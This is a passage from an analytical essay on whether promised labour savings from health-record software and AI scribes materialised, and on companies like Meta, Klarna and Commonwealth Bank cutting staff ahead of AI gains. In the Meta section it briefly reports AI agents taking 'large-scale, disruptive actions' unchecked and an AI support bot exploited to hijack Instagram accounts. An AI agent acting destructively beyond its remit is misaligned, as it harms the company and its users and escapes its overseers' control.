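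The 2005 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, which leaves out the self-employed. The 2010 and 2025 figures come from the 2012 and 2026 editions of the bureau's occupational guide *Medical Transcriptionists*. The industry categories also changed slightly, so small differences between the rows mean little.

After 2010, total employment dropped by 56% and hospital employment by about 86%, which is too much for differences in definitions to explain. RAND's 73.5% saving on transcription therefore looks reasonable as a forecast of T. The Bureau attributes the reduced need for transcriptionists to speech recognition and language processing, which let physicians document a visit as it happens. These tools also make the remaining transcriptionists faster, because many now correct drafts produced by software.

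Some of the hospital jobs moved elsewhere. Between 2005 and 2010, the number of transcriptionists fell at hospitals and rose at companies that sell support services, and some providers sent dictation abroad. A hospital's payroll could therefore shrink even if people elsewhere were typing just as many of its notes.

The lack of typists does not fully explain why doctors typed their own notes. The Wisconsin health system used its logs to find physicians who might benefit from transcription or voice recognition and offered them help, but few of those observed used such tools regularly. Some may have found it quicker to type a short note than to dictate it and check it later.

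The timing of the job losses matters for the comparison with AI companies. There were about as many transcriptionists in 2010 as in 2005, and the Bureau expected their number to grow by 6% by 2020. Hospitals as a whole had evidently not dismissed transcriptionists because of RAND's projection. Their number fell sharply in the years when most hospitals adopted the software.

The national totals cannot show whether a particular hospital dismissed its transcriptionists before checking how much longer its doctors were working. Showing that would require the dates of both the dismissals and the time measurements at individual hospitals. The health-record case therefore provides little direct evidence of anticipatory cuts. It is much better evidence that work can move to higher-paid people without appearing in the budget, which can happen whether an employer cuts staff early or late.

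### The hiring of scribes

Many clinics later hired people to take over the typing from clinicians. San Francisco's public clinics introduced a new EHR between 2011 and 2014, after which their clinicians reported stress and more record-keeping in the evenings. *Primary care scribes* (Lowry, Orr and colleagues, 2017) describes how the clinics responded, starting with a pilot of four scribes in 2013. By late 2016 they had 40 volunteers, mostly students hoping for a career in health care, and five paid coordinators to recruit, train and supervise them. The programme cost about $150,000 over 22 months, even though the scribes were unpaid.

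Clinicians reported spending 14.0 minutes finishing their notes after a session with a scribe and 30.2 minutes after one without. Visits with a scribe were 2.4 minutes shorter. The clinics with scribes left as many notes unfinished after three days as those without. Clinicians chose whether to take part and estimated their own time, so the savings are approximate.

In a four-hour session with ten visits, a scribe saves the clinician about 40 minutes, 24 during visits and 16 on notes afterwards. This is a poor exchange in hours, since the scribe works all four to save those 40 minutes. At $100 an hour, the clinician's saved time is worth about $67, while a scribe paid $18.50 an hour, as most of the coordinators were, would cost $74. Using volunteers made the programme affordable. The clinician could also look at the patient instead of the screen, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

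A transcriptionist saves money over a scribe by not having to sit through the visit, but a scribe can do more, such as opening test results and filling in the EHR's required fields.

Results elsewhere were mixed but mostly favourable. Wolfe and Welsh describe a study in two emergency departments where documentation fell from 44% to 28% of a clinician's shift after scribes arrived, and time with patients rose from 37% to 48%. They also cite an estimate, from a review of 20 studies, that a scribe lets an emergency clinician see about one more patient in ten hours, though with low certainty. In a small trial by Danak and colleagues, physicians looked at the computer for 16% of the visit with a scribe and 30% without, but did not finish their charts any sooner.

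Human scribes typically cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, as Pelletier and colleagues note, and need dozens of hours of training. Any account of what EHRs saved on typing should include these costs. AI scribes have since begun to compete for the same work.

### Burnout

Burnout is a long-term reaction to stress at work, marked by exhaustion, detachment and a lack of any sense of accomplishment. Wolfe and Welsh cite a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues, covering 37 studies and 66,556 people, in which about 40% of clinicians were burned out. Those who spent more than six hours a week on the electronic health record (EHR) outside work had 2.43 times the odds of burnout, which is less than 2.43 times the risk. If 30% of the clinicians with fewer hours were burned out, about 51% of those with more hours would be.

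The association does not show that the software was the cause. Exhausted doctors may write notes more slowly, and a badly staffed clinic can cause both burnout and late evenings. Arndt and colleagues list other causes, including staff shortages, changing regulations and closer scrutiny of costs. Of the studies that Moy and colleagues reviewed, only five measured burnout or stress.

If the workload does drive doctors away, losing them could cost more than any saving on typists. Arndt and colleagues write that some of the Wisconsin physicians had chosen to work part time to compensate for their workload, at about 70% of full time on average. A physician who goes from 40 hours a week to 28 provides 12 fewer hours of medical care, which the accounts would show as a lower salary bill.

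### Billing and regulation

Defenders of EHRs can object that the software is blamed for long notes that rules would have produced anyway. American clinicians write notes to treat patients, but also to justify bills, satisfy auditors, report on quality and defend themselves in court. Pelletier and colleagues cite research finding that American documentation was four times as long as in comparable countries and took 25% more time. Western Europe was ahead of the United States in adopting EHRs, according to Kellermann and Jones, so EHRs alone do not make notes that long.

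The objection is right that American notes are longer, but their length explains only part of the time spent on them. If they are four times as long as notes in other countries and take only 1.25 times as long to produce, clinicians must be filling them quickly, probably with templates and copied text. Without the extra 25%, the Wisconsin physicians' 84 minutes on notes would fall to about 67. They would still spend that time under other countries' lighter rules, though they would have spent some of it on paper notes too.

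American doctors also had to justify their bills on paper, so billing requirements can explain an increase only if they grew or became harder to meet. Both seem to have happened. Pelletier and colleagues write that pressure for longer notes accompanied the introduction of EHRs. The subsidy programme added its own requirements, and the San Francisco scribes had to learn which boxes to tick so that their clinics could attest to meaningful use. Some guidelines became "hard stops", screens that a clinician cannot pass without acknowledging something, whereas a doctor in a hurry could leave a box empty on a paper form.

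Arndt and colleagues point out that clinical staff could enter orders that a doctor gives aloud or ticks on a paper list, but that cautious rules in some health systems restrict this. The 43 minutes of order entry are therefore also partly due to hospitals' own policies on who may use the software, which a hospital could change without buying a new system.

The software can still be criticized because it was often hard to use and made extra requirements easy to impose. An insurer or regulator that wants one more item of information can have a field added to a form, and clinicians then have to spend time completing it. If the billing explanation is right, the same software might have saved time under simpler rules. That is little help to a hospital that has based its staffing on the projected savings, because its doctors have to fill in the field no matter who asked for it.

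## Whether the gains from health records came later

In 2013 Kellermann and Jones still expected the savings to come once hospitals had adopted the software and reorganised their work around it. Economists have a general argument for expecting such a delay. If it applies to health records, the disappointing results of the first decade may mean only that researchers measured too early.

### Why a gain may come late

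A new technology often raises productivity only after people change how they work. A hospital that installs electronic health records has to train its staff, redesign its forms and decide who may enter which orders. This work takes many hours and produces nothing the hospital can bill for, so output per hour falls at first. If the new routines are good, output per hour later rises above its old level. Economists call this path a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

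Suppose a clinic has ten clinicians who each see ten patients a day. One of them spends a year redesigning how the clinic uses its new records software to handle test results, and the other nine see 90 patients a day instead of 100. If the new routine then lets each of the ten clinicians see 12 patients a day, the clinic sees 120. Someone who measured only the first year would conclude that the software had made the clinic 10% less productive.

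In *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023) apply the argument to medicine. They write that general purpose technologies, which have many uses across many industries, often disappoint for years, and that they are harder to introduce in health care than in most fields. They think generative AI may shorten the usual delay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (Colliver, 2023), Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is optimistic about generative AI despite the slow arrival of electronic health records and the failure of IBM's Watson Health, an earlier AI venture.

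Defenders can use the argument that gains come later to excuse almost any result. If a hospital has saved nothing after five years, they can ask for ten. A fair test has to follow the same hospitals for several years and measure savings at those that had the means to reorganise.

### Hospital costs after adoption

Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, used Medicare claims for 2.5 million admissions to 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Hospitals adopted the software at different times, so she could separate its effect from general trends. Adoption raised billed charges by an estimated 1.3%, though the estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. She found no savings even five years after adoption, and little change in deaths, harmful drug reactions or readmissions.

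RAND's projection ran for 15 years to allow time for the whole country to adopt the software, but RAND counted each hospital's savings from the time that hospital adopted it. A hospital that had used an EHR for five years should already have been saving money. These were early systems, though, and later ones may have done better.

Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied operating costs at thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Costs rose slightly on average after hospitals adopted electronic health records. They fell after three years in places where IT use was intensive, but were still higher after six years elsewhere. This is likely because hospitals in IT-intensive places could more easily hire people who knew how to install, adapt and fix the software.

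This is good evidence that gains can come late, but also that waiting is not enough to produce them. A hospital that dismisses skilled staff while productivity is low may lose the people who would have raised it. Its wage bill would fall immediately, and managers could mistake that saving for the promised gain.

The finding concerns the supply of IT skills, so it gives a hospital no reason to keep staff whose work is no longer needed, such as clerks who fetched paper charts. Skilled labour may also explain only part of the difference, because places with a lot of IT tend to be large cities, whose hospitals differ in other ways.

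*The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* (2021) reports that more than 95% of non-federal acute care hospitals had certified software by 2017. Low adoption could no longer explain missing savings in hospitals, yet the evidence on costs remained mixed. *The Value of Electronic Health Records* (2022) reviewed research since the 2009 subsidy law and found that most studies with financial measures showed some improvement. But one of those studies, by Adler-Milstein and colleagues, found that hospitals with more of the software spent no less per patient day.

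Some of the gains did not save the country money. *Financial effects of health information technology*, another review, found that when studies reported a financial benefit, it usually went to providers and less often to those who pay for care. Better billing was one source. When a hospital bills more for the same treatment, its patients' insurers pay the difference.

Review of Optometry's *EHRs cut health care costs a bit* reports a more favourable result from a comparison of three communities that adopted EHRs with six that kept paper records. Outpatient care cost $5.14 less per patient per month in the communities with EHRs, a saving of about 3%. Saving that much on each of 300 million people would total $18.5 billion a year, about a quarter of RAND's $77 billion. This estimate leaves out hospital stays, where RAND expected much of the saving, and it extrapolates to the whole country from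 only three communities that adopted EHRs.

When nearly all hospitals had the software, the National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* still found no study showing a favourable effect across the industry. It also cites RAND's 2005 work for the claim that comprehensive data sharing might save $80 billion a year. The citation is fair because connected systems were one of RAND's conditions, but it shows how long a projection can stay in use while one of its conditions remains unmet.

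### Trials of AI scribes

AI scribes are the newest attempt to relieve clinicians of typing. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the software's draft, so the highest-paid person in the room does the checking.

Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA ran the first randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). For two months, 238 physicians in 14 specialties had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival called Nabla, or to neither. Writing time fell by 41 seconds per note with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That 23-second difference would save a physician who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes. DAX made no significant difference to writing time.

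Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, which probably reduced the effect. If all the time Nabla saved came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each.

Burnout scores improved by about 7% with both products, including the one that saved no measurable time. Some of the relief may come from not having to type or remember details during a visit, but physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild safety event.

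*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports larger time savings at UW Health in Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians began using a product called Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes a day after the researchers excluded extreme values. The reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer significant after a similar correction. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, but professional fulfilment did not change significantly.

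The Wisconsin team also had 7,966 notes scored for quality, apparently by a language model, and the average for accuracy was 4.44 out of 5. That average doesn't show how many notes contained a serious mistake. The team also warned that the vendor could change the software without notice, so a scribe might work differently in week 15 than in week 2. To catch such changes, they compared documentation figures every two weeks. This kind of checking has to continue for as long as the hospital uses the product.

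A much larger study, without random assignment, followed clinicians at five academic institutions for more than two years. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with over 6,700 who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* gives these reductions as 3% and 10%. EHR time outside working hours did not change significantly. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved two to three times as much time, but only 32% of adopters used one that often. Their visits may have suited the software best.

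### Why early reports sounded better

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers who used an AI scribe in simulated visits spent 69% less time on documentation. In the five-institution study, the reduction in ordinary practice was 10%. A hospital that planned its staffing from the simulation would have expected to save almost seven times as much time as the scribes saved in practice.

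A large total can also make small savings per person look impressive. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a report that Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks across more than 7,000 physicians. That works out to less than 14 minutes per physician per week.

Clinicians' estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for logs. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but those beliefs had no overall association with the changes in the logs. At Akron Children's Hospital, Pelletier and colleagues found that clinicians with an AI scribe reported spending 1.1 fewer hours a week writing notes outside work, while the logs showed no difference in time outside scheduled hours. The logs did show an overall saving of 14.8 minutes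 a day, so the clinicians were right that the software helped.

The evidence on burnout is encouraging but uncertain. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and the proportion with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no separate control group, and novelty could have affected the results over such a short period. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) found no significant change in burnout, although frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) pools the research, and its range of likely results in new settings includes no effect.

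Researchers know less about the errors AI scribes make than about the time they save. Ekstrom found few systematic analyses of errors, and the limited ones reported frequent omissions and lower accuracy in complicated visits. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research on language models that write clinical notes, in which about 1.5% of nearly 13,000 sentences contained invented content and 3.5% involved omissions. If the invented content were spread at random, about 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one sentence with some. Omissions are harder to correct because a clinician reading the draft has to remember what is missing.

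AI scribes can also give other people more to read. In a study of 46 clinicians that Wolfe and Welsh summarise, time spent on notes fell by 20.4%, but the notes became 20.6% longer. Measuring only the note-writer's time leaves out the extra reading for the next doctor who opens the chart.

### Alberta's provincial rollout

Alberta, a Canadian province with a public health system, built its own AI scribe instead of buying one. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a nine-month pilot in which 197 emergency physicians used it for 21,548 sessions. The province then opened it to other departments, and about 2,000 people had registered by the end of September 2026. Of the roughly 1,700 registered a month earlier, 43% had used it in the previous 30 days.

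About 70 physicians answered each question in a survey. They typically estimated saving 16 to 30 minutes a shift, and rated documentation quality lowest. They still had to correct each draft and paste it into the EHR by hand. The pilot had no control group and did not measure burnout or error rates, so it is better evidence that a province can run such a system than that the system saves time.

It cost less than $30 per physician per month to run, excluding staff, compared with $99 to more than $600 for commercial products. One developer did most of the work of setting it up and maintaining it. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge the risk in this, since Alberta's low costs depend heavily on a skilled employee who would be hard to replace. The hospitals that saved money in the study by Dranove and colleagues probably depended on their skilled employees in much the same way.

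### Human scribes and billing

UW Health cut its use of human scribes as it introduced AI scribes more widely. The number of clinicians with a virtual scribe, a person who listens remotely and writes the note, fell from 250 to 35. Costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a scribe. Afshar and Baumann describe this as part of the rollout that followed their trial, so UW Health had some results before it made the cut. There is little public evidence on whether other hospitals waited for results.

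Even so, the trial mainly compared AI scribes with clinicians' usual methods, such as typing and templates, rather than with human scribes, which only 12 of the 66 participants had used before. In 710 visits to one emergency department, described by Wolfe and Welsh, clinicians spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribe's for adults but worse for children.

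Over a ten-hour shift with 20 adult patients, the extra 2.5 minutes per patient would take 50 minutes of a physician's time. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $83, while a human scribe paid $18.50 an hour would cost $185 for the shift. The hospital saves money by switching, but the physician takes back some of the work.

Billing has risen as well. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 physicians. Those who adopted AI scribes saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed for 1.81 more relative value units, the points that American insurers use to price medical work. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers did not reject more claims. Much of it probably came from the extra visits, which help patients who need appointments. Any part that came from billing the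 same visits more thoroughly would add to national spending.

In the five-institution study, the extra revenue was only $167 a month per clinician. That would pay for a cheap commercial scribe but not an expensive one.

### The burden in 2026

About two decades after RAND's projection, clinicians are still typing. Before adopting AI scribes, primary care clinicians in the five-institution study spent about one hour in the EHR for every hour of clinical care, according to NEJM Clinician. Medical specialists spent about 50 minutes and surgical specialists about 45. The scribes saved roughly two minutes. Ekstrom notes that nearly half of American physicians report symptoms of burnout, which costs an estimated $4.6 billion a year in turnover and reduced hours.

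The burden was also still growing until recently. Wolfe and Welsh cite a study of 141 primary care physicians who spent 28.4 more minutes on EHRs per eight hours of appointments in 2022–23 than before the pandemic. If AI scribes saved these physicians the 13.4 minutes found elsewhere, that would undo less than half of the increase.

Some of the shortfall against RAND's forecast was clearly due to delay. Hospitals took longer than expected to adopt the software, and most of the fall in transcriptionists' jobs came after 2010. Delay doesn't explain clinicians' time as well. If the gains were only late, the time clinicians spend on records should have been falling by 2022, years after most hospitals had adopted EHRs. The pandemic and the growth in patient messages may have hidden an improvement, but nobody has shown that there was one.

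Most of the shortfall in clinicians' time looks like extra work that RAND left out of its projection and that a later invention, the AI scribe, has begun to reduce. AI scribes are partly a late gain from digital records, since their notes need a digital record to go into, and they may well improve. But RAND projected savings from the software of 2005, when the technology that now drafts the notes did not exist. Much of what AI scribes save is also typing that doctors used to leave to a transcriptionist.

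Even when a gain does arrive, someone has to do the work until then. In the places where Dranove and colleagues found savings, costs took three years to fall. If a hospital there had cut ten posts on the day it installed the software, it would have lost 30 person-years of work by the time its costs fell. A hospital elsewhere that made the same cut would have lost 60 person-years after six years, and its costs would still have been higher than before adoption.

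## Companies that cut staff ahead of AI gains

Several large companies have dismissed staff since 2024 because they expected AI to do the work, though few hospitals seem to have done so. Meta is the best-documented case because Reuters obtained many of its internal plans.

### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior staff drew up a plan called Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Katie Paul of Reuters described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would oversee the agents. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. One human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff. The layoffs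 would come in two waves, in May and November, and Meta would also close vacant posts and push out people it considered poor performers.

Meta's executives admired how startups in Asia organised themselves around AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026). Meta planned to replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title "builder". By June at least 11 units had introduced pods. But a startup that has always been small has never had to work out what departed staff used to do. Gergely (2026) makes a similar point in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, noting that such companies stay small as they grow, whereas Meta meant to shrink within a year.

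The plan assumed that a small team with agents could do as much as a large team had done before. If a team loses 60% of its people, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much to keep output steady, an increase of 150%. The Next Web cites a June post in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reported that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users had risen by only 36%, far short of 150%. If that 36% gain came from the same number of people and measured everything they did, Meta could have kept its output steady with about 26% fewer people.

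Even 26% is probably too high, because the agents also created work. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% in a year, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70%, so the average incident took about a fifth more staff time. But some of the extra work on internal platforms may bring later benefits that a count of new features would not include.

On 20 May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. Zuckerberg had called off planning for a second wave of layoffs the night before. In the same week, Meta moved 7,000 other employees into AI roles. It also scrapped plans to fill 6,000 open posts, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). Vacancies therefore made up more than 40% of the 14,000 posts it gave up.

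Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then employees were in open revolt, internal data on the agents was disappointing, and some investors doubted that Meta's AI spending was worthwhile. Meta confirmed that the project existed and that it had considered cuts of 60%. But it said these were scenarios for certain teams, that it had left out several major units, and that moving people to other jobs had always been an option, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

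Meta has since reversed some of the changes. In June Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that the company had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce around AI, Reuters reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (2026). Meta let some engineers return to their old teams. In September, months after layoffs that disproportionately affected managers, it was asking staff in its new Applied AI division whether they wanted to become managers again. Tronco attributes this to Business Insider, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter.

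At a meeting in July, Zuckerberg conceded that agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected over the previous four months, but he still expected benefits within three to six months. That period ends in January 2027. He has said that he expects no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which does not rule out cuts to single teams this year or any layoffs in 2027.

### What happened in the smaller teams

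Much less evidence is available about the teams that lost the most people. Gergely reports that some lost 30 to 40% of their staff and struggled with the workload. He talked with teams whose key engineers had moved to labelling data for AI training, and says those engineers took their knowledge of the teams' systems with them. He gives no measurements, and a team that had just lost a third of its members could hardly be neutral about it. Still, these teams were better placed than Meta's executives to know what work they could no longer do.

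Gergely is guessing in other parts of the newsletter, and mostly says so. He suspects that Meta planned to lay off 30 to 40% of the whole company, and has a hunch that Zuckerberg feared losing to a startup.

The dates cast doubt on Gergely's claim that the layoffs and transfers also caused a series of outages. Before the layoffs, in March, infrastructure teams had warned about reliability, and in April an internal post had blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions" that people would be unlikely to take. In June, after the layoffs, hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by exploiting Meta's new AI support bot, but nobody has shown that anyone Meta dismissed or moved would have prevented it. The cuts may have made incidents slower to fix, but Meta has not published a comparison of repair times before and after 20 May, which would help to settle that.

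### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to make 45 call-centre workers redundant, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the figure. A month later the bank reversed the decision and acknowledged that call volumes had not fallen, according to Switzer.

The bank's case was weak even on its own figure. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. At ten minutes a call, that is about 333 hours a week, or the work of nine full-time staff. The average call would have had to last about 50 minutes to occupy all 45. The staff may have done other work that the bot also took over, and nobody spends the whole day on the phone, but those allowances would have to be very large to account for the other 36 or so jobs.

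The Commonwealth Bank claimed to have already measured the gain, so its cut was not quite anticipatory. A company can make the same mistake with a measurement as with a forecast if nobody outside the project checks it. In this case the union checked the bank's claim, and it had reason to be thorough because its members' jobs were at stake.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has a mixed record, though it is often cited as a failure. According to Live in the Future, it cut 3,104 positions and claimed that AI had replaced them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given cost too much weight in its customer service decisions and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

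Klarna did not return to its former size, though. In November 2025 it reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 in early 2024, and had saved it $60 million. If those figures are right, Klarna kept most of the gain and hired people for the cases the assistant handled badly. But 853 is little more than a quarter of the 3,104 lost positions, so the assistant cannot explain most of them. Klarna had also stopped hiring and let people leave without replacing them.

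### Companies that kept the gain

A company in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study based on interviews at 58 of Anthropic's customers, is a clearer example of success. Neely (2026) recounts in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that the company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The company had the agent working before it changed its plans, and it cut positions that were still unfilled. If the agent had performed poorly, the company could still have hired the reviewers, with only a delay. The task also suits software because the company already had written rules and a person can check whether a document meets them.

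At Anthropic, the entry-level share of technical hires fell from nearly 30% to 9% after March 2025, and the entry-level share of technical staff fell from about 21% to 14%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways.

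Researchers quoted in *The Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives for the report, since the company sells the tools in question and was preparing for a stock market listing. The figures also describe shares of staff rather than headcounts, and a fast-growing company can hire more juniors than before while their share falls. Anthropic's case is therefore evidence that a company can measure a gain and keep it, but not that it could have done so with fewer people.

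Fortune (2026) reported that Block, a payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026. Gergely puts the number at about 4,000 people. Dorsey said that AI tools and smaller teams were already enabling a new way of working. It is too early to tell whether he was right, and Block does not appear to have published figures that could be used to test his claim.

### How common early cuts are

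Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. According to heidicusters in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, while 2% reported large layoffs tied to AI already in use.

Comparing the 60% with the 2% overstates the contrast, because the 60% includes reductions of any size and the 2% covers only large ones. A company that cut five jobs after a successful trial would appear in neither figure. Intelligibberish (2026) reported that only 2% of the cuts were based on actual results, but the survey did not find this. The 60% is still high, and it comes from the people who made the decisions.

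Another survey, by researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, seems to contradict it. More than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% saw none on labour productivity (Tangermann, 2026, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*). If 60% of those firms had cut staff because of AI, far more than 10% should have reported an effect on employment.

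The two surveys questioned different executives, which may explain much of the difference. The wording may explain some of the rest. An executive who left ten posts vacant because of what AI might do next year could truthfully answer that AI had not yet affected employment, because the decision was based on a forecast. Three years is also a long time for this technology, and the agents that Meta was counting on did not exist for most of that period.

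Anthropic's interviews suggest that early cuts show up more in reduced hiring than in layoffs. Two thirds of the 58 companies, or roughly 39, said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two of those described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely writes that most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from posts left empty after someone resigned. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) adds that nine companies cut outsourced work, such as software development and customer service, so some of the people who lost work were never on the payroll.

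Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety and not to represent the economy. All of the companies were paying Anthropic for Claude. The two-thirds figure may therefore be too high for business in general, but it may be a fair guide to AI companies, which use the tools at least as heavily.

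### Whether the cuts paid off

*AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with return on investment. Companies that did well out of automation had cut about as much as those that did badly, so their success doesn't show that cutting staff improves returns. The cuts may still have helped, because a struggling company might have done worse without them.

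Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks that layoffs can prevent the productivity gains companies expect from AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of job reviews, thousands of company financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs (Fortune, 2026). They found that employees' feelings about AI were one of the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use it, and that layoffs attributed to AI made those feelings worse. On average, share prices hardly moved when companies announced such layoffs.

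The mechanism is plausible because people who expect to train their replacement have little reason to report which parts of their job the software does well. At Meta, the share of employees with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in its half-yearly survey. Huxiu describes an executive in the Anthropic study whose employees would not tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking the dog. An employer in that position cannot measure its gain from AI. However, Ma's evidence is observational, and badly run companies may have both unhappy staff and poor productivity for reasons unrelated to AI.

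### AI as an excuse

Some of these cuts may have had little to do with AI. A company that hired too many people or lost customers can make the cuts sound better by telling investors that it is becoming more efficient. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the view that blaming a hiring slowdown on AI is politically safer than blaming it on unpredictable tariffs. According to Intelligibberish, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics doubts that companies are replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

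Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, cut more than 1,000 jobs in the second half of 2025 and said that its adoption of AI did not cause the cuts. Unions and customers may dislike AI as an explanation for job cuts as much as investors like it, so the explanation a company gives probably depends on its audience. *Job disruption by AI remains limited* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an employment firm, attributed 12,304 announced job cuts to AI in early 2026, or 8% of the total. That number could be too high because some companies use AI as an excuse, or too low because it leaves out posts that companies never filled.

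Gergely points out that Meta had record revenue and profits, so it was not using AI as an excuse to hide weak business. The internal documents also show that executives planned for agents to do the work. But the layoffs had another purpose, which Tronco describes as freeing up resources for AI development. Assuming each of the 8,000 employees cost $400,000 a year, Meta would save $3.2 billion a year. It planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so the saving would cover about 2.5% of that.

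When a company uses AI only as an excuse for layoffs, the results don't show whether AI can replace the staff. The company's real reason matters less to the employees who remain. If it dismisses reviewers to please investors and announces that software will do their work, the remaining employees will have to do whatever the software can't.

### What it costs to reverse a cut

The Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision easily because it did so within a month, when most of the 45 people had probably not yet left. Meta's earlier layoffs give an idea of how long a full reversal takes. By Gergely's account, Meta laid off 25% of its staff in 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 had hired back to its 2022 headcount. This took about two years, even though Meta is one of the richest employers in the world and was recruiting software engineers, who are far more numerous than experienced alignment researchers.

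Rehiring to the old headcount does not restore what the former staff knew. Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers because of AI, and it predicted that companies would reverse about half of such layoffs, often by hiring offshore or at lower wages. If that forecast is right, many of the posts will go to different people. An engineer who was laid off may never have written down why a strange-looking safeguard is in the code, because colleagues could ask.

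Small teams also have less room for absence. Gergely reckons that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to alerts without neglecting them. In a pod of four, if one person is on holiday and another is off sick, the remaining two have to do everything. AI agents can watch for alerts all night, but a person still has to decide what to do about the ones they cannot resolve.

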